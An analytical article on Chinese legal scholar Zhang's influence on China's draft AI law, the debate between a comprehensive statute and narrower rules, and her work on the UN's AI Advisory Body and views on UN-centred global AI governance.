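Zhang is not in the table because Sheehan traces no provision to her. In his 2023 paper, he named her, Sun Ping, Liang Zheng and Xue Lan as particularly notable scholars in the debate, and promised that later papers would explore what they and others had contributed. The 2024 study traces Sun's research from academic papers to the magazine and into the rule, but names Zhang only in a diagram's short list of academics who shape the debate.

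This is only weak evidence against TIME's claim, because most of the drafting happened in private. Sheehan could trace an unusual term or a scandal, but a lawyer who fixes a definition in a closed workshop leaves no public record, even if the fix matters more than the term. Sheehan's study also does not cover the origins of the 2023 generative AI measures. It independently confirms that Zhang was a prominent voice, which is a smaller claim than TIME's.

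Comparing texts does not settle what part Zhang played either. Article 48 of the 2024 draft requires invisible marks in AI products and services, and visible labels where the public might be misled. China issued new labelling measures in 2025, but these may not derive from the draft, because the deep synthesis rules had already required both a digital watermark and a conspicuous label in 2022. Zhang (2026), *Progressive AI regulation*, an article for China Daily, describes the 2025 measures as building on those earlier rules.

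A scholars' draft can also have little effect on the final law even when the government asks for it. The academic Zhou Hanhua told DigiChina that a government office had asked his team to work on personal data protection, and that they produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years. By the time China passed its Personal Information Protection Law in 2021, technology and law had changed so much that little of the 2005 text was visible in it.

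Zhang's draft may be becoming outdated in the same way, and faster. It has no specific rule for AI agents, which she now treats as a central liability problem. If the legislature takes several more years, its drafters may find the 2024 text more useful as a list of questions than as a source of wording.

### One law or many?

There is still no official draft to compare it with. In June 2023 the State Council said it would begin preparing an AI law for the legislature that year. The State Council and the National People's Congress Standing Committee both released their annual plans on 11 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026).

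The State Council's plan calls for faster progress on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. It also calls for laws and rules on important uses of AI and on what all AI depends on, such as data, computing power and algorithms. At a press conference that month, Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng spoke of speeding up both research and progress on the comprehensive legislation, according to Huanqiu, which suggests that a finished bill is still a long way off.

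The Standing Committee was more cautious. Its plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划*, lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review, and none of them is an AI law. AI appears in a third category, preparatory projects, which the responsible bodies are to research and draft, with review depending on circumstances. In this category, the plan names 22 laws to write or amend, including ones on pharmacists and blood donation, but refers only to legislative projects "in areas such as" online violence and AI, which leaves open whether the result will be one AI law or several measures. A separate clause lets the legislature add bills that party decisions require, so the timetable could change quickly.

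Zhang supports both a general AI law and narrower ones. She told The Paper in July 2026 that AI legislation is a system and that one statute cannot realistically solve every problem. A high-ranking law would set the basic principles and main concerns now, and later legislation would cover particular technologies and uses. In her China Daily article, she defended the existing "small, fast and targeted" rules on similar grounds. She argued that regulators had responded to each technology as it raised concerns, most recently human-like AI companions in 2026, and that each rule built on the last. She called this a transition towards a more comprehensive legal framework.

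The law she described in 2026 is slimmer than the one her group drafted in 2024. The 2024 draft has nine articles on special uses, including courts, news, medicine, social media bots and credit scoring. Her 2026 description would leave most of those to later rules. She had already argued for a statute of general provisions in 2024, so she may only have changed her emphasis, or the draft may reflect a compromise among seven authors.

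Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued for waiting longer to write the general law in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). He said that narrow rules have worked so far, and that AI can differ so much between industries that a law covering all of it may contain little more than empty principles. Meanwhile, legislators could learn from court cases and local experiments. He would have the general law written once they understood the technology, its uses and the existing regulation well enough.

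His warning about empty principles is fair, and parts of the 2024 draft support it. Article 7 requires companies to take "necessary" measures to ensure safety, which is too vague for an engineer to act on. But the condition that legislators first understand the technology is hard to meet, because AI is likely to keep changing faster than they can study it.

Wang Yi, another scholar at the same academy, argues the opposite in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026). Wang writes that rules scattered across many fields leave some problems unregulated and regulate others twice, and that China should write a dedicated AI law with public trust as its central purpose.

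The lack of an AI statute is also causing difficulty for courts, according to lawyers and other experts whom Phoebe Zhang of the South China Morning Post quoted in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* (2026). But her main example partly supports Zhi. A Hangzhou court needed only ordinary employment law to rule against a company that had fired a worker who refused a demotion and pay cut after being told that AI could replace him.

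The better argument for acting sooner is that a law would outrank the present departmental rules. Zhi himself wants algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment moved from those rules into higher-ranking law, to give them more authority. Where no higher law applies, the maximum fine under the recommendation algorithm rules is 100,000 yuan, which a large platform would barely notice. Only a higher-ranking law could introduce penalties like the 50 million yuan in Zhang's draft. Dai Xin, vice dean of Peking University Law School, suggested to Legal Daily a law that would concentrate on who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Such a law could be fairly short and still avoid the empty principles Zhi warns about, and legislators would not have to predict what AI will look like in five years.

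## What did Zhang do at the United Nations, and what does Zhang want from global AI governance?

Zhang's most prominent international role was her seat on the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented on 26 October 2023. Guterres warned that malicious uses of AI could erode trust in institutions and endanger democracy. He wanted governments, companies, academics and civil society to work out together how to contain such risks and spread the benefits. Henshall (2023) pointed out in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* that the advisory body had little power of its own, but that its advice could shape a future UN agency for AI.

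### Thirty-nine members, one report

The office of the UN's technology envoy chose the 39 members, with input from UNESCO and other UN organisations. They came from 33 countries, and 20 were women, according to Global Times' *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023), an interview with Zhang in a Chinese state-run newspaper. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a former Spanish state secretary for AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* also lists executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates and a Franciscan friar who specialises in ethics. When reporters asked about conflicts of interest, a UN official replied that including so many different interests would make the body impartial.

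The other Chinese expert was Zeng Yi, who directs a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Besides Zhang, members with legal backgrounds included an Egyptian lawyer, the chief legal adviser to a Mexican Supreme Court justice, and a Brazilian lawyer who had led her bar association's data protection commission.

Members of the UN AI Advisory Body served in a personal capacity, so Zhang did not formally represent China, although Global Times reported that she felt honoured to do so. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), describes itself as a majority consensus and says that no member had to endorse every point. It therefore does not show that Zhang agreed with a particular recommendation, let alone that she wrote it.

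There appears to be no public evidence of what Zhang proposed inside the body, which working groups she joined or which passages she drafted. Tsinghua University reported that she chaired a panel discussion on international AI governance, but that was a separate event.

Similarities between Zhang's views and the final report don't show that she influenced it. In November 2023, for example, Zhang said that the risks of an AI model depend partly on the language its users speak, and the final report links bias in AI systems to a failure to reflect the world's languages and cultures. But the members from Senegal, Japan and Kenya had as much reason to raise this as she did.

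### What the body recommended

The members worried that a few countries were making the rules for everyone. They looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. The UN AI Advisory Body made seven recommendations, beginning with these four:

- **A scientific panel:** independent experts would publish a yearly report on what AI can do and how risky it is, along with shorter reports when new dangers appear.
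- **A policy dialogue:** twice a year, governments, companies and civil society would compare their approaches, and states could volunteer information about serious AI incidents.
- **A standards exchange:** standards bodies, companies and scientists would keep a register of definitions and ways of measuring AI systems, because words such as "fairness" and "safety" have no agreed technical meaning.
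- **A capacity network:** linked training centres would give poorer countries access to expertise, computing power and data.

The other three were a global fund for AI, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate the rest. The members did not propose a new agency that could inspect or license AI systems, although Henshall had reported that the body might set out detailed plans for an agency.

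The first two recommendations have gone furthest. At the Summit of the Future in September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which provided for a scientific panel and a dialogue. The body's report came out the same month, so states must have been negotiating over these ideas while the body was still finishing its work. This makes it hard to say how much credit even the body as a whole deserves.

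The General Assembly settled the panel's details in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members on 12 February 2026, New York time. The Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and Wang Jian, an expert in cloud computing, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026). Zhang is not a member and appears in Li's China Daily article on the list of candidates only as an outside commentator.

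The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its 40 authors come from all five of the UN's regional groups, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). China Daily (2026) reported that the UN had scheduled the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for the following week in Geneva.

The Advisory Body finished its assigned work with the September 2024 report. The UN does not seem to have announced a formal end date, and Chinese media have kept using the title. *Expert* (2025), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN, still called Zeng a member in October 2025, and The Paper addressed Zhang as an expert of the UN's AI advisory body in July 2026. "Former member" would be more accurate for both Zeng and Zhang, and neither belongs to the new panel.

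### Cooperating where countries already agree

Zhang gave her fullest account of global AI governance to Global Times in November 2023, days after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. China, the United States and more than two dozen others had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the risks of advanced AI. Zhang called it an important step and said it proposed international mechanisms for safety cooperation, research, supervision and education. Her reading was generous, because the signatories backed a research network but did not set up an international supervisor.

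Zhang argued for cooperation because AI risks cross borders whether governments are friendly or hostile. She thought a full global consensus was not yet possible, because countries differ in how advanced their AI is and how much experience they have in regulating it. In her view, they should therefore start with what they already agree on.

Zhang cited watermarks on AI-generated content and companies' advance assessments of their systems as common ground between China and the United States. A then-recent White House executive order called for both, and Chinese regulators were using similar measures. Such common ground can be fragile, however, as President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Zhang was less hopeful about US export controls on AI chips, which she said might slow China briefly but would ultimately lead it to speed up its own research and development.

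Much of the interview followed the official Chinese line. Zhang praised the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had published the month before, and said China supported working within the UN. At a Shanghai conference the following July, Premier Li Qiang also called for governance frameworks based on broad consensus, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024).

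Her point about language was more original. She said that a Chinese chatbot needs careful screening for ambiguity, sarcasm and insulting slang, and that models built mainly around English may distort meaning in other languages. She described this as a translation step, which is a loose account of how such models work, but her practical concern is sound. A company that tests its safety filter on English insults may not know whether it catches Chinese ones, especially those that depend on a pun.

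Global Times also asked why people in China voiced less concern about advanced AI than people in the West. Zhang answered that China was still a follower in the industry, though she insisted that its laws had always taken security seriously. By that logic, concern in China should grow as its models catch up. Official statements, at least, now express more concern. In 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that AI must always remain under human control.

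### A say for every state, and rules for armies

In June 2024, while the Advisory Body was still working, Zhang told a seminar that the UN should be the most important international organisation in global AI governance. TIME quoted the remark and reported that she had been outspoken about regulating military uses of AI and giving every nation, whatever its size, a say in global AI standards.

TIME did not quote her on either point, so it is unclear whether she wants to ban some autonomous weapons, require a human to approve each strike, or only have armies test their systems more carefully. China had already made a similar general call in 2021, when it submitted a position paper on regulating military AI to a UN arms-control conference.

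Her view on smaller states is also close to official policy. In a speech at the UN, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, named fairness and inclusiveness among the principles for AI governance, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. In *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, a People's Daily essay on China's role in global AI governance, Chen Zhimin (2026) argues that states of every size should take an equal part in setting the agenda and writing the rules. Chen calls the UN the "main channel" for this.

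The position appeals to China, which can often find support among developing countries at the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution that China had promoted on helping countries build their AI capacity. But the argument doesn't depend on who benefits from it. If a hospital in a small country buys a foreign diagnostic system, a bad standard puts its patients at risk just as it does patients in the exporting country.

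Including developing countries in AI governance may still achieve little by itself. The Advisory Body found that none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters for training large AI models was in a developing country. A government without its own engineers or computers would struggle to challenge a company's claim that its model is safe. In a July 2026 interview with Xinhua, the head of a Singapore academy for the digital economy warned that governance could create a new inequality if it only controlled risks and did not help poorer countries build their abilities.

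### Zhang's comments in 2026

Zhang returned to the differences between countries in February 2026, when she commented in China Daily on the new scientific panel. She said that each country's economy, politics and level of technology constrain its AI policy, and that the panel would give policymakers everywhere an objective and rigorous assessment to work from. This fits her 2023 argument, since governments that disagree about rules might at least accept the same evidence.

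She also expected the panel to help in a global AI crisis by quickly identifying the relevant people and organisations and starting a coordinated response. This went well beyond the Advisory Body's recommendation of a panel that writes reports. If an AI agent began disrupting hospital computers in ten countries over a weekend, forty part-time experts could probably find the right engineers and explain the problem to ministers. But they could not order a company to shut the agent down, and they have no emergency staff. Zhang's idea would need either a larger mandate for the panel or a separate body for emergencies.

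In July 2026, The Paper asked Zhang about China's path in global AI governance. She mostly described how China governs AI at home. She said China balances high-quality development with high-level security, and weighs safety, industrial innovation and the public interest together. It uses tools such as algorithm filing and data security, she said, while leaving room for innovation. "High-quality development" and "high-level security" are stock phrases of Chinese policy, and this was the least distinctive of her answers on the subject.

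That same month, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had promoted. Chen presents it as a supplement to the UN and says it is open to all countries. It could still test Zhang's 2024 view that the UN should come first. It has far fewer members than the UN's 193, which may make it quicker to act, but states outside it have no reason to accept its rules. If China put most of its money and attention into the Shanghai organisation, the UN could become less important in practice, even if officials still called it the main channel.

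### Is the UN too slow and too weak?

The main objection to a UN-centred system is that it moves slowly and has no power over the companies that build the most powerful models. The dates support the claim that it is slow. The UN proposed an advisory body in 2020 and formed it in 2023, and the scientific panel that followed published its first findings in July 2026. Massoud (2026), in *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, reported that the panel warned in those findings that AI was advancing faster than scientists could fully understand it or governments could regulate it.

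Most leading AI developers are in the United States or China and are subject to those countries' laws. If the UN panel found that a new model could help criminals break into power grids, it could publish a warning and governments could discuss it at the dialogue, but only a government with authority over the developer could stop the release. Zhang's 2024 draft law would give Chinese regulators far more power over a Chinese developer, including random inspections and large fines, than any UN body has.

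Zhang does not seem to have answered this objection directly. In 2023 she told Global Times that it was too early to discuss what kind of international regulator countries could build, because they were still negotiating. Some Chinese and Western scientists were already calling for an international regulator, with compulsory registration and audits for advanced systems. Zhang did say mechanisms under the UN were the most likely to build consensus.

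This is a good reason to negotiate at the UN, since a rule written by a few rich countries would have trouble winning acceptance elsewhere. But it does not address the UN's slowness, which comes partly from seeking consensus among so many governments. Seeking consensus also leaves the largest AI powers free to refuse any rule that would seriously constrain their own companies.

Zeng offered a more modest defence in 2025, telling CGTN that nobody should expect one platform to solve every problem and that the UN's job was to inspire other international organisations to contribute. On this view, the UN can supply shared evidence and bring in countries that other groups leave out, while national regulators enforce rules on developers. The UN has built something close to this, but it works only if the countries with the leading developers choose to regulate them.

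Governments have not settled how long the UN should keep this role. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says member states could renew the UN's work on AI or strengthen it, for instance by having the dialogue produce a negotiated text or by starting talks on a legal instrument. It says they could also decide that the new institutions are ineffective and end the UN's AI mandate.
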